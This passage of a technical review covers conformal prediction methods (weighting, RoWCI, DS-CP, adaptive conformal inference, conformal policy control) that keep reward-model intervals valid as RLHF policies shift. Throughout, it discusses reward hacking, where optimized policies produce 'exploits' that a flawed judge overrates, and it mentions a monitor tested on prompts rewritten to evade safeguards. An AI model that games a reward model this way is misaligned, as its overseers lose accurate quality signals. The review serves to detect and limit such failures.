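The reference policy must be able to produce every response that the new policy can. A language model meets this condition when it samples from its full distribution, because it gives every sequence of tokens a positive probability. But developers often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. If they did so when they collected the calibration responses, the new policy may give responses that could never have appeared in the calibration set. The ratio is infinite for those responses, and the theorem does not apply.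 Even finite ratios can be too large for useful intervals.

Finally, the developers must be able to compute the ratio from the probabilities each policy uses to generate text, after any temperature setting or restriction on tokens. They therefore need access to both policies' probabilities, but the judge or reward model can remain a black box.

For best-of-n, the ratio has a simple form. If F is the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, and there are no ties, then

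w = n · Fⁿ⁻¹

With n = 4, a response that scores higher than 90% of the others has a weight of about 2.9, and a median response has a weight of 0.5. Developers can estimate F by scoring more responses to the prompt, without any new human labels.

Lee and colleagues chose a robust variant of weighting for their reward intervals because variation in a judge's input that is unrelated to quality can make the weights unstable. Exact ratios have the same problem. If a policy changes only its most common opening phrase, the probability of every response containing that phrase changes too. The weights then reduce the effective sample size even if the reward model's errors have not changed.

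## Estimating the shift to a new domain

A team that calibrates on chat prompts and then deploys the same policy for medical questions has to estimate the likelihood ratio from examples, because nobody knows how probable a given prompt is in either domain. This requires prompts and responses from the new domain, but no human ratings of them.

If the policy has not changed, the ratio depends only on the prompt. If the policy has changed, the team multiplies the estimated ratio for the prompt by the ratio for the response, which it can compute exactly.

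### Training a classifier to recognize the new domain

The usual method is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from target inputs. If p(x) is the probability it gives that input x comes from the target domain, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = (number of calibration inputs / number of target inputs) · p(x) / (1 − p(x))

where the numbers refer to the classifier's training data. Suppose it trained on 1,000 chat prompts and 500 medical ones. A chat prompt about back pain with p = 0.6 gets a weight of 2 × 0.6/0.4 = 3, while one about holiday plans with p = 0.02 gets about 0.04. The weights then take the place of the known ratios in the weighted threshold.

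The formula needs accurate probabilities, but a classifier can sort inputs well even when its probabilities are inaccurate. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 barely affects the sorting but roughly doubles the weight. *KMM-CP* (2026) identifies this sensitivity as a weakness of classifiers, along with highly variable weights when the domains barely overlap. It instead uses kernel mean matching, which picks weights so that the weighted calibration inputs and the target inputs have similar averages across a large family of features. This doesn't require estimating either density.

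According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), if a classifier distinguishes the two domains almost as well as the best possible one, the density ratio computed from it is the exact ratio for two distributions close to the real ones. Using that ratio as a weight still requires cutting off extreme values.

If the team trains the classifier on inputs outside the calibration set, the weighted intervals are valid for the distribution the estimated weights describe, even if it differs from the real target. Coverage on the target falls short by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the chat-and-mathematics example, mathematics made up 10% of calibration prompts and 50% of prompts in use. If the estimated weights describe a mix with 30% mathematics, the distance is 0.2, so 90% intervals are guaranteed to cover at least 70% of ratings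 in use. The actual loss is usually smaller. For example, intervals that cover 98% of chat ratings and about 71% of mathematics ratings cover 90% of the estimated mix and 85% of ratings in use.

*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) used conformal sets to search for inputs with exceptional outcomes, and replacing the true ratios with learned ones had little effect on coverage. Learning the ratios is harder for text from two different domains.

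### Why text is harder

A good classifier can tell medical questions from casual chat almost perfectly. Suppose one is trained on equal numbers of each and assigns a probability of being medical of 0.001 to each of 1,000 calibration prompts and 0.999 to every medical prompt. The calibration weights then add up to about 1, while each medical prompt has a weight of 999. A 90% interval is finite only if the test prompt's weight is at most a ninth of the total calibration weight, so every medical response gets an infinite interval. If medical prompts could never have occurred in the calibration data, the density ratio is undefined.

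The effective sample size does not reveal this problem. All 1,000 calibration weights in the example are equal, so it is 1,000, the highest possible value. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) measures overlap more directly, by how much the old policy visits regions typical of the new one. The figure was only 19% to 49% for meaningfully different policies, and the paper argues that low overlap limits precision even when the ratios are exact. (It estimates average scores, not intervals.)

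Many differences between two domains are unrelated to a judge's errors but still make the weights more extreme. Suppose 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text contains a number, have no effect on the judge's error. Each is independently true for 50% of calibration inputs and 80% of target inputs. With 1,000 calibration examples, weighting by one of these features reduces the effective sample size to about 735. Weighting by ten reduces it to about 46, and weighting by all 20 reduces it to about 2. Ignoring all 20 would keep it at 1,000 without harming coverage.

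Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, call the general problem information overload. To solve it, they estimate the shift in a short summary of the input instead of the full text.

A summary can also leave out too much. Suppose a text embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers, captures the topic of a response but not its tone. In the earlier example, optimization made confident-sounding exploits more common and cut coverage to 68%. The mix of topics did not change, so weights based on this embedding would all be 1 and coverage would stay at 68%. Weighting by a summary works only if responses with the same summary have the same distribution of labels and errors in both domains, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift in the full text.

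### Weighting judgment states

The method of Noh and colleagues is called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI). Lee and colleagues, three of whom also worked on RoWCI, adapted it for their training method and describe the steps:

1. A frozen LLM judge turns each prompt and response into a judgment state, a structured description with few possible values.
2. On one set of labelled responses, fit a small model that predicts the label from the state.
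3. On a second labelled set, compute that model's absolute errors.
4. Train a classifier to tell the states in the first set from the states of unlabelled target responses, and convert its probabilities into weights.
5. Compute the weighted threshold from the errors, with the target response's own weight at infinity.

The ratio is much easier to estimate when there are few states, and counting would be enough. If a state accounts for 5% of 1,000 calibration responses and 10% of 1,000 target responses, its weight is 2, with a standard error of about 0.33. The method assumes that each state in the target domain also occurs in the labelled data, and that the distribution of labels for a given state is roughly the same in both.

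Noh and colleagues prove that RoWCI recovers the target coverage in the space of states. In their experiments with changes of model, response policy and topic, its coverage was closer to the target and more stable than that of the other methods they tried. Of the evidence on methods for unknown shifts, this applies most directly to reward and preference judgments, because it concerns LLM judges and includes a change of policy.

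The proof does not specify which state to use. If the judge does not detect the feature that causes its errors, the state may well omit it too. For example, a judge that treats confidence as quality might describe an exploit and a good answer in the same terms.

RoWCI produced the intervals in Lee and colleagues' word-picking experiment, where average coverage stayed above the target. Their larger experiment also changes the domain, from labelled mathematics problems to unlabelled prompts from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. The method refits the weights at every update. In a published example with eight responses to one question, the interval for the wrong answer is 0 to 0.12. Six correct answers share the interval 0.71 to 1, presumably because the judge described them alike, and the interval for the seventh is 0.48 to 1. All eight intervals contain the true reward,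 which is 0 or 1, but Lee and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the training signal, so it is not evidence of a coverage rate.

### Weighting by the meaning of the prompt

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, use a ready-made sentence embedding as the summary. Their method, DS-CP, turns every prompt into 384 numbers and trains a domain classifier on those. But 384 dimensions are still enough to separate many domains, and the target prompts can again get enormous weights. DS-CP therefore replaces the test prompt's weight with the largest calibration weight. The threshold is the smallest value for which

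(weight of calibration errors up to q) / (total calibration weight + largest calibration weight) ≥ 1 − α

This gives one threshold for the whole target domain, and the threshold is rarely infinite. A bound in the paper implies that a 90% threshold is always finite if the effective sample size is at least 81.

The replacement also discards the evidence that the domains do not overlap. In the example with perfect separation, all 1,000 calibration prompts have the same tiny weight, so DS-CP returns the ordinary unweighted threshold. With the default setting, multiplying all the calibration weights by a constant leaves every share unchanged, so uniformly low weights do not make the method more conservative, contrary to what Lin and colleagues write.

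The coverage theorem by Lin and colleagues is a weighted version of the total variation bound by Barber and colleagues. It holds at every sample size, but it subtracts a loss from the guaranteed coverage that nobody can compute without labels from the target domain. Lin and colleagues show that this loss is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar error distributions and the heavily weighted calibration prompts are close to the test prompt.

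DS-CP was tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an older exam benchmark, with 16 open language models. Each question had six options, and the prediction sets were meant to contain the correct one 90% of the time. The questions covered 17 subjects, which gave 272 pairs in which one subject was used for calibration and another for testing. For every model, the coverage of ordinary conformal sets fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, it was below 90% on more than half of the pairs, though sometimes only slightly. DS-CP raised the median coverage of every model and made severe failures less common, but its sets were modestly larger.

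Lin and colleagues argue that DS-CP does more than enlarge every set, because it helped most where ordinary coverage was worst. However, raising the threshold uniformly would produce some of the same pattern, since coverage already near 100% has little room to rise. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary sets of the same average size would separate the two explanations.

### Avoiding the ratio

Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, do not estimate the ratio at all. They fit a threshold h(x) that varies with the input, using quantile regression with a loss like the one Park and colleagues used for process rewards. Let h be any weighted sum of a fixed list of features. At the minimum of the loss, every other weighted sum g of those features satisfies

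average over calibration data of g(x) · (1[S ≤ h(x)] − (1 − α)) = 0

where S is the nonconformity score and 1[S ≤ h(x)] is 1 if the set covers the label and 0 if it does not. If the true likelihood ratio r is one of these sums, the equation also holds for g = r. Averaging over calibration data with weights r is the same as averaging over the target domain, so coverage in the target domain is exactly 1 − α. Nobody has to know which sum is the ratio.

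This is the result with unlimited data. A list of features long enough to contain the ratio may overfit a limited number of labels, so the method, LR-QR, adds a penalty that pulls the threshold towards a multiple of r:

average over calibration inputs of (βh(x) − r(x))²

Expanding the square gives one term with h², one with r·h, and one that does not depend on h. The average of r·h over calibration inputs equals the average of h over target inputs, so both terms that involve h can be computed from unlabelled examples without knowing the ratio r. Joshi and colleagues explain that without the penalty the method is ordinary quantile regression, and that with a very strong penalty the threshold becomes proportional to the best available approximation of the ratio. They recommend a stronger penalty when there are many unlabelled examples relative to labelled ones.

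With enough data, coverage falls below the target by at most (1 − α) times the average distance between r and its best approximation, plus an error that shrinks as the samples grow. For a 90% target, an average distance of 0.1 could lower coverage by 9 percentage points, and more data would not reduce that loss.

The clearest results come from a collection of cell images, where the task is to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. Joshi and colleagues tested on each of 14 laboratory experiments in turn, calibrating on the other 13. Coverage of ordinary conformal sets was, on average, 5.4 percentage points above or below the 90% target. Weighting with a classifier's ratio reduced the average gap only to 4.0 points, while LR-QR reduced it to 1.6, with sets of similar size.

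They also predicted crime rates in 1,994 American communities from 127 variables. They calibrated on communities at or below the median share of one racial group and tested on those above it. LR-QR again came closer to the target than the alternatives. But no test community could have appeared in the calibration data, so the true ratio is undefined, and neither weighted conformal prediction nor LR-QR has a guarantee there. The good result must come from thresholds that happened to extrapolate well.

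### Updating the estimate as prompts arrive

A deployed model may see a different mix of prompts each week. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the ratio after every prompt. To remove false statements, it splits each response into claims, scores how likely each claim is to be true, and deletes those that score below a threshold. The threshold should leave no false claims in at least 90% of responses.

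The ratio is the exponential of a weighted sum of features, and the method updates the feature weights with each new prompt and response. Since nobody knows how fast the prompts are changing, the method runs several estimators that restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps, and combines them according to their past performance. It does not need labels showing which claims in the new responses were false.

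The theorem assumes that the true ratio always has this exponential form and never exceeds a fixed bound. The average error rate over T steps then differs from the target by a quantity of the order of

max(T^(−2/3) · V^(2/3), T^(−1/2)) + n^(−1/2)

ignoring logarithmic factors. V is the sum of the changes in the input distribution from step to step, and n is the number of calibration examples. If the distribution keeps changing by the same amount at every step, V grows in proportion to T, and the first term never shrinks. Even when the bound is small, it allows a run of bad responses in one week as long as other weeks compensate.

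Hu and colleagues simulated four kinds of changing mixture on medical questions (MedLFQA) and short biographies (WikiData). The table gives the range across all four. The group-wise method is meant to give the same guarantee within chosen groups of prompts.

| Method | MedLFQA: responses without false claims | MedLFQA: claims kept | WikiData: responses without false claims | WikiData: claims kept |
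|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Group-wise conformal | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact was also tested on real user prompts in chronological order, with the first half used for calibration. It missed the target for roughly the first 50 prompts and came close to it after about 150, while ordinary conformal filtering stayed below it throughout. After a sudden change of domain, the guarantee would therefore fail for a period, even if nothing else went wrong.

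### From test answers to human ratings

The methods differ in what their experiments measured and in what their theorems promise.

| Method | Subject of the experiments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| RoWCI | scores from LLM judges | finite-sample if the ratio between states is exact and labels given the state do not change |
| DS-CP | multiple-choice answers | finite-sample, minus an unknown loss |
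| LR-QR | crime rates and cell images | approximate, for large samples |
| CoFact | true and false claims | approximate, on average over a long run |

The weights depend only on the inputs, so a team could use any of these estimators unchanged with human ratings as labels. For LR-QR, the features could come from the last layer of the reward model, as Joshi and colleagues used the last layer of an image classifier. DS-CP uses only prompts, so after a policy update its weights would also have to include the ratio of response probabilities.

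The coverage measured on exam questions and biographies does not carry over to preference judgments. An exam question has the same correct answer whoever marks it, but a company that moves from chat to medicine may well hire doctors to rate the responses, and they may apply different standards. No estimate based on unlabelled text can detect that change in standards. The exam questions and biographies were also not selected to exploit a judge's errors.

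A team can avoid estimating the ratio by collecting a modest number of ratings from the new domain. With 100 independent ratings of target responses, ordinary split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average, and the true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points. Estimating the ratio is therefore most useful when even 100 ratings are too expensive or slow to collect, or when the domain changes again before the team can collect them.

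## Correcting the intervals from a stream of new human labels

Weighting works only if a team knows or can estimate how the responses have changed. A team that keeps collecting human ratings can instead widen later intervals when a rating falls outside its interval and narrow them when it falls inside. Unlike *CoFact*, which tracks changing prompts without labels, this method needs labels, but it works under any change, including new annotators who rate the same response differently.

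### The update rule

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, turned this idea into a method called adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The target miss rate α stays fixed, but the level that sets the threshold, αₜ, changes with every label. For response number t:

1. Set the threshold to the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration errors and issue the interval. If αₜ is below 0, the interval contains every possible label. If αₜ is above 1, the interval is empty.
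2. Collect the human label. Set errₜ to 1 if the interval missed it and to 0 if not.
3. Update the level: αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Gibbs and Candès used a step size γ of 0.005. With α = 0.1, a miss then lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update changes αₜ by less than γ, so it could fall below −γ only if it were already below 0 and then fell again. This cannot happen, because when αₜ is below 0 the interval contains every label, so the interval cannot miss and the update raises αₜ. Similarly, αₜ cannot rise above 1 + γ, because when it is above 1 the interval is empty, so the interval must miss and the update lowers αₜ.

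Second, adding up all the updates gives

αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ · (αt − number of misses in t labels)

Since the left side stays in a narrow range, the number of misses can't drift far from αt. After T labels,

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This argument doesn't use probability, so it holds even if an adversary picks each label after seeing the interval. It also holds if the reward model changes between labels, or if the team trains the policy on earlier labels. In that last case, exact weighting would have required thousands of training runs.

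The bound shrinks slowly. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it is 181/T, so the average miss rate is guaranteed only to within about 0.18 of the target after 1,000 labels and about 0.018 after 10,000.

Most of that slack allows for too few misses. The level starts only 0.1 above zero, so the proof allows at most 21 misses more than the target at any time, which limits the miss rate to 12.1% after 1,000 labels and 10.2% after 10,000. The figure of 0.18 covers the case where the level climbs from 0.1 to 1 because the intervals have been too wide. If a sudden shift follows such a climb, about 200 extra misses can occur before the intervals are wide enough.

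The coverage guarantee is weak over short runs. After 70 labels, 21 extra misses would mean a miss rate of 40%. This is consistent with the 70-round experiment by Prinster and colleagues, in which a baseline that adjusts after each miss did not maintain its coverage.

### Choosing the step size

A larger γ tightens the long-run bound. With γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.019 after only 1,000 labels. But three misses in a row would lower the level from 0.1 to −0.035, and the next seven intervals would contain every possible rating.

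Gibbs and Candès analyse this trade-off using the ideal level, the one that would give a miss rate of exactly α at a given moment. In a model where the environment switches between hidden states and has settled into a steady pattern, the best γ under their bound is

√(2 × average change in the ideal level per label)

A γ of 0.005 suits an ideal level that moves by 0.0000125 per label. If the level moves by 0.001 per label, the formula gives a γ of about 0.045. This model of drift fits RLHF poorly, because the ideal level may barely move between policy updates and then jump at each one.

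One of their experiments does contain jumps. They predicted vote totals in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 presidential election, ordered by time zone from east to west. With a fixed level, coverage dropped well below 90% when the time zone changed. With ACI, coverage over stretches of 300 counties stayed near 90% throughout. However, ACI received the true total after every county.

Several later methods choose the step size from the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues list *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), also by Gibbs and Candès, among them. A simpler variant, quantile tracking, adjusts the half-width q directly:

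qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + ηₜ(errₜ − α)

On a 1-to-5 scale with a step ηₜ of 0.05, a miss widens the interval by 0.045 points on each side and a hit narrows it by 0.005. If the largest possible error is B and the steps never grow, the average miss rate after T ratings is within (B + η₁)/(η_T · T) of the target. B is 4 on this scale, so after 1,000 ratings the average miss rate is within 0.081 of the target.

### What a long-run average permits

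A method that ignores the response can also achieve 90% coverage by returning the whole scale nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time.

ACI can end up close to this. Suppose the policy now produces only exploits, whose errors exceed every error in the calibration set. ACI misses 23 times in a row before its level falls below zero. From then on, about nine in ten intervals contain every possible rating and the rest miss. Coverage approaches 90%, but no interval is informative. Continually adding new errors to the calibration set fixes this, because a finite threshold can then cover the exploits. Gibbs and Candès recommend re-estimating the quantiles from recent data for this reason.

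*Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* (2024) proves that even without a shift, when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the method with a fixed step returns empty or all-inclusive sets infinitely often. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, such as in proportion to t^(−0.6), and the distribution of errors stabilizes, coverage of the next label converges to the target.

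Shrinking steps weaken the worst-case bound. If the first step is 0.5 and later ones shrink at that rate, the bound after 10,000 ratings is 0.23, compared with 0.008 for a fixed step of 0.05. The method also reacts more slowly to each new policy. A team could raise the step again after every policy update, but the theorem requires steps that never grow, so the bound's count of ratings would restart at each increase.

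The long-run guarantee also does not apply to the next response on its own. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it weaker than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream. Coverage of 100% in the first half of a training run and 80% in the second half satisfies it.

Gibbs and Candès show that, under their hidden-state model, the miss rate at a typical step is close to the target if the ideal level moves slowly. If the calibration errors describe the current errors well, then with the best γ the typical gap from the target is at most about 7 percentage points when the ideal level moves by 0.0000125 per label, but it can be 21 points when it moves by 0.001. The intervals are therefore least reliable just after a large policy update.

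### Getting human labels during RLHF

The biggest obstacle in RLHF is that the reward model, not people, scores the responses during training. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, used quantile tracking for robots, whose policies also change the data they will see next. They acknowledge that their method needs the true value soon after each prediction. A legged robot gets it by walking over the terrain whose shape it predicted, but a language model gets no such feedback from writing a response.

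Labelling every response would be expensive. For InstructGPT, even one rating per prompt in the final training step would have taken about as much labelling as training its reward model did. A team with that many ratings could also train on them directly.

A team can instead label a random 5% of responses and update the level only on those. Because the sample is random, the labelled responses have the same miss rate, on average, as the rest. Over 10,000 responses, the limit of 21 extra misses applies to about 500 labels, so the expected miss rate over all responses is at most 14.2%. If the team picks responses for a reason, such as low confidence, the guarantee covers only the kind of responses it picked.

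In iterated RLHF, a team collects a batch of ratings, updates the policy and repeats. It can apply the ACI update once per batch, using the batch's miss rate in place of errₜ. The proof still works, but T is now the number of batches, so ten batches of 1,000 ratings give the same worst-case bound as ten single labels. With γ = 0.5, the miss rate averaged over the ten batches could be as high as 21%.

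Ordinary split conformal prediction on each batch already gives the intended coverage for the policy that generated it, so ACI is useful only for correcting the coverage lost at the next update. Suppose the target miss rate is 10% and every update doubles the miss rate of intervals calibrated on the previous policy. Recalibration alone would then give a 20% miss rate after each update. With γ = 0.5, ACI lowers the level from 10% to 5% after the first 20% miss rate, and the next policy's miss rate is 10%. This works only as long as successive updates raise the miss rate by a similar factor.

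Annotators may take days to return ratings. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) studies a version of the method in which the outcome for response t sets the level for response t + τ. With a delay τ of 5, the outcome for response 1 sets the level for response 6, and the outcome for response 2 sets the level for response 7. The method therefore splits into five sequences that share no information, and the long-run bound becomes five times looser.

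Sharing one level and updating it whenever a label arrives leads to far fewer extra misses in the worst case. Once the level is below zero, new intervals cannot miss, so only intervals already awaiting labels can lower it further. With the settings above, there are at most about 20 + 0.9τ extra misses. For a delay of 100 responses, that is about 110, compared with about 2,100 for the separate sequences. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) analyses a variant in which the longest delay widens the range of the level in a similar way, so the delay adds to the bound rather than multiplying it.

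El Halabi and Brandt argue that the effect of a label delay depends on how long old errors remain informative. In their simulations, the ratio of these two times explained interval quality well when the correlation between errors faded steadily, but less well when the errors switched between regimes. In RLHF, a policy update can abruptly make old errors uninformative. If the policy changes every 500 responses and labels arrive 2,000 responses late, each correction is based on a policy from four updates ago.

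**Labels in place of predictions.** Some systems get a label only when they pass a case to a human and issue no prediction themselves. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, designed a method for this case. Over T rounds, it requests a label with probability T^(−1/3), which is 5% for 8,000 rounds. Each label shows how every threshold on a fixed list would have performed, and the method then favours thresholds that cover the label with small sets. If it chooses among M thresholds, its expected coverage is at least

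β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where β is a setting between 0 and 1, and rounds without a prediction count as misses. With 32 thresholds and 8,000 rounds, even β = 1 guarantees only 76%. A guarantee of 90% takes about 105,000 rounds and 2,200 labels. Updating ACI on the same number of random labels gives a tighter bound on expected misses, but it has no counterpart to the method's second guarantee, which compares its trade-off between coverage and set size with that of the best single threshold.

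The guarantees of Skalse and colleagues also require a stream that does not react to the method's choices. Training a policy on the requested labels, or penalizing it for wide intervals, would violate this assumption. When every response is labeled, ACI's bound holds without it. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents another method for labels that arrive only some of the time. It uses prior knowledge about the task and keeps long-run coverage.

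A stronger LLM judge could rate every response immediately, avoiding the cost and delay of human labels, but the guarantee would then cover the judge's ratings instead of human ratings. If the judge and a human would disagree in 5% of cases about whether the interval missed, the human miss rate could be as high as 15% when the judge's is 10%.

Optimization can make this gap much larger. In the earlier example, exploits rose to 28% of responses, and fixed intervals covered 68% of human ratings. Suppose the judge rates the exploits as highly as the reward model does. Its ratings of them then fall inside the fixed intervals, which appear to miss only 4% of ratings overall. ACI narrows the intervals until they miss 10% of the judge's ratings. Those misses are all on ordinary responses, and the intervals still miss the human ratings of the exploits, so coverage of human ratings falls from 68%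 to 62%. A stronger judge helps only if it detects the reward model's errors, and a team needs some human ratings of current responses to check that it does.

### Recent uses with language models

Skalse and colleagues tested their method on safety monitoring, using a small language model that sorted prompts into 14 classes, one for safe prompts and 13 for kinds of risk. The model had trained only on ordinary prompts, and its accuracy fell from 78.5% on those to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. With labels for about 5% of the prompts, the method needed larger prediction sets than ACI, which used every label, to reach similar coverage. Skalse and colleagues call the difference "surprisingly small".

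The experiment shows that sparse labels can be enough when users change how they write. But the risk categories were fixed, and no policy was learning from the monitor's output. In one test on the rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 thresholds, coverage was 72.1% and the sets averaged about three of the 14 classes.

*Conformal Prediction-Enabled Sequence-Level Policy Optimization for Reasoning Language Models* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CSPO, a method that uses conformal quantiles inside the training loop. Training often reuses a batch of responses for several updates. To keep these updates from going too far, training clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, so that moving the ratio beyond a set band brings no further gain. Earlier methods fix the band in advance, while CSPO sets it from a buffer of recent ratios.

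The score in the buffer is

W = (new probability / old probability)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens. If a 500-token response becomes 22,000 times as likely, W is only about 1.02. In the main experiments, the buffer holds scores from the last two training steps. The band runs between a low and a high quantile that together leave out 10% of the scores, and CSPO extends it if necessary to include 1, the value for a response whose probability has not changed.

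The band therefore covers how far the policy has moved on a response since the start of a training step, not a reward, rating or preference. The rewards come from checking answers or from a simulated environment, so no human labels are involved. There is also no exact coverage guarantee. Yang and colleagues bound the probability that a new score falls outside the band by 10% plus terms for sampling error and drift, which they cannot compute from the training data alone.

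A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with CSPO solved an average of 34.1% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.4% for GSPO, which clips the same score with a fixed band. On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, CSPO's success rate was 64.1%, 10.9 percentage points higher than that of DAPO, another training method. These results do not measure how often new scores fell inside the band.

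CSPO can refresh its buffer at every step because computing W requires only the probabilities of a response under two versions of the policy. A buffer of reward errors would need new human ratings for each refresh.

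## Limiting the policy so that the guarantee carries over

Reweighting and recalibration both adjust the interval after the policy has moved. Developers can instead keep the interval fixed and let the policy move only as far as a stated risk limit allows. *Conformal Policy Control* (ICML 2026) gives a method for this with a finite-sample guarantee. The user picks a loss and a tolerance α, and the method searches for the most heavily optimized policy whose expected loss stays at or close to α.

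The loss can be any bounded quantity observable for a single response, such as whether a human rejects it. To preserve a reward interval's coverage, a team would fix the interval in advance and set the loss to 1 if the human rating falls outside it and 0 otherwise. The tolerated miss rate needs to be higher than the interval's miss rate under the reference policy. If both are 10%, the team can't make any change to the policy that causes more misses. It could instead build intervals that cover 95% of ratings under the reference policy and allow coverage to fall to 90%.

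### The bias from choosing a policy

Weighting the loss of each old response by its likelihood ratio gives an unbiased estimate of a new policy's expected loss without new labels. If a team estimates the loss of every candidate policy this way and deploys the least conservative one that looks safe, the choice favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low.

Suppose ten candidates all have a true miss rate of 12%, and the team estimates each rate from a separate set of 100 ratings. Each candidate has about a one-in-three chance of an estimated rate of 10% or less, so the chance that at least one looks safe is 98%. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. If all candidates share the same ratings, the errors in their estimates are correlated, which weakens the effect but does not remove it.

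Testing the chosen policy on fresh ratings would remove the bias, but this requires collecting responses from a policy that may be unsafe, and starting again if the policy fails the test.

### A cap on the likelihood ratio

*Conformal Policy Control* makes the candidates differ in a single number, β, which caps how much more likely a response may become. (It is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) With π₀ for the safe policy and π for the optimized one, the capped policy is

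π^(β)(y | x) = min(π(y | x), β · π₀(y | x)) / ψ(x)

where ψ(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Suppose 5% of the safe policy's responses are exploits, and the interval misses all of their ratings but covers every other rating. As in the earlier example with a KL coefficient of 0.5, optimization raises the share of exploits to 28%, which makes exploits 5.6 times as likely as before and ordinary responses 0.76 times as likely.

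| Cap β | Exploits, and therefore misses | Drafts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 5.0% | 76% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 77% |
| 1.6 | 10.0% | 80% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 87% |
| 5.6 | 28.0% | 100% |

The last column refers to rejection sampling, which produces responses from the capped policy without computing ψ(x). The system drafts a response with the optimized policy, accepts it with probability min(1, β/likelihood ratio), and otherwise drafts another. With a cap of 1.6, it accepts every ordinary response and 29% of exploits. For small caps, drafting with the safe policy and adjusting the acceptance rule is more efficient. A team can change the tolerance without retraining either policy, but every use takes extra compute for the rejected drafts.

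### Calibrating the cap

To choose β, the team needs human-labelled responses from the safe policy that it did not use for training.

1. Start with a β small enough to give back the safe policy.
2. Compute each calibration response's weight, wᵢ = π^(β)/π₀, and the largest weight that any new response could have, w_max.
3. Estimate the risk as (Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ + w_max · B) / (Σ wᵢ + w_max), where B is the largest possible loss.
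4. Raise β until the estimate exceeds α, and use the last value that passed. If even the starting value fails, deploy the safe policy.

The terms with w_max play the same role as the extra B in ordinary risk control.

Suppose the calibration set contains 200 ratings and the interval misses 10 of them, all of them exploits. With a tolerance of 10%, the largest cap that passes is 1.45, and the capped policy's true miss rate is 9.2%.

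The search starts from the smallest cap because the estimated risk may not rise steadily with β. If the estimates at caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 6%, 9%, 12% and 9.5%, a search down from the largest cap would choose 8, while the upward search chooses 2. The estimate at 8 might be low by chance, and the method rejects any cap above one that looks unsafe.

### What the theorem requires

With exact weights, the expected loss of the deployed policy is at most

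α + max(α, B − α) · ε

where ε measures how much the chosen cap depends on single examples. It is the average relative change in the cap when one example in the calibration set replaces another. The ratio cap makes this a useful measure, because raising β by 1% changes the probability of any response by at most about 1%.

In the example, swapping one exploit in the calibration set for an ordinary response raises the cap from 1.45 to 1.61, an increase of 11%. If ε were 0.1, the theorem would guarantee a miss rate of at most 19%, almost twice the tolerance. With 2,000 ratings and 100 exploits, the same swap changes the cap by only 1%. The guarantee is therefore weak when bad responses are rare and the calibration set is small.

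The theorem also depends on these conditions:

- The safe policy's expected loss is at most α. Any existing policy qualifies if its risk is acceptable to the user.
- The loss always lies between 0 and B.
- The mix of prompts stays the same, and so does the loss that people assign to a given response.
- Every response that is possible under one of the policies is possible under the others. Mixing a little of the safe policy into each optimized one ensures this.
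- Developers can compute the probability that each policy gives to a response.
- The starting value of β passes the test in step 3. Developers can check this on their own calibration set.

Exact weights are infeasible to compute when the calibration data come from several rounds of training. The implementation in *Conformal Policy Control* treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates the largest possible weight from samples. The theorem does not cover these approximations.

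If the held-out ratings come from a single safe policy, the weights are again simple likelihood ratios, but they now include ψ(x), which differs between prompts. A team could estimate ψ(x) by sampling responses to each calibration prompt, which requires no human labels.

The guarantee holds on average over prompts and calibration sets. In the example, the true miss rate averages 9.9% over all possible sets of 200 ratings, but it exceeds 10% for about 45% of them because those sets happen to contain few exploits. If a set contains only five, the cap rises to 2.7 and the true miss rate to 16%.

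The bound also permits the new policy to fail on prompts that the safe policy handled well, provided the average stays low. For decisions about whether to treat a person, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) limits this kind of harm by bounding the probability that someone receives a treatment and does worse than without it. It does not limit how far a policy may move.

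### Losses that can rise and fall

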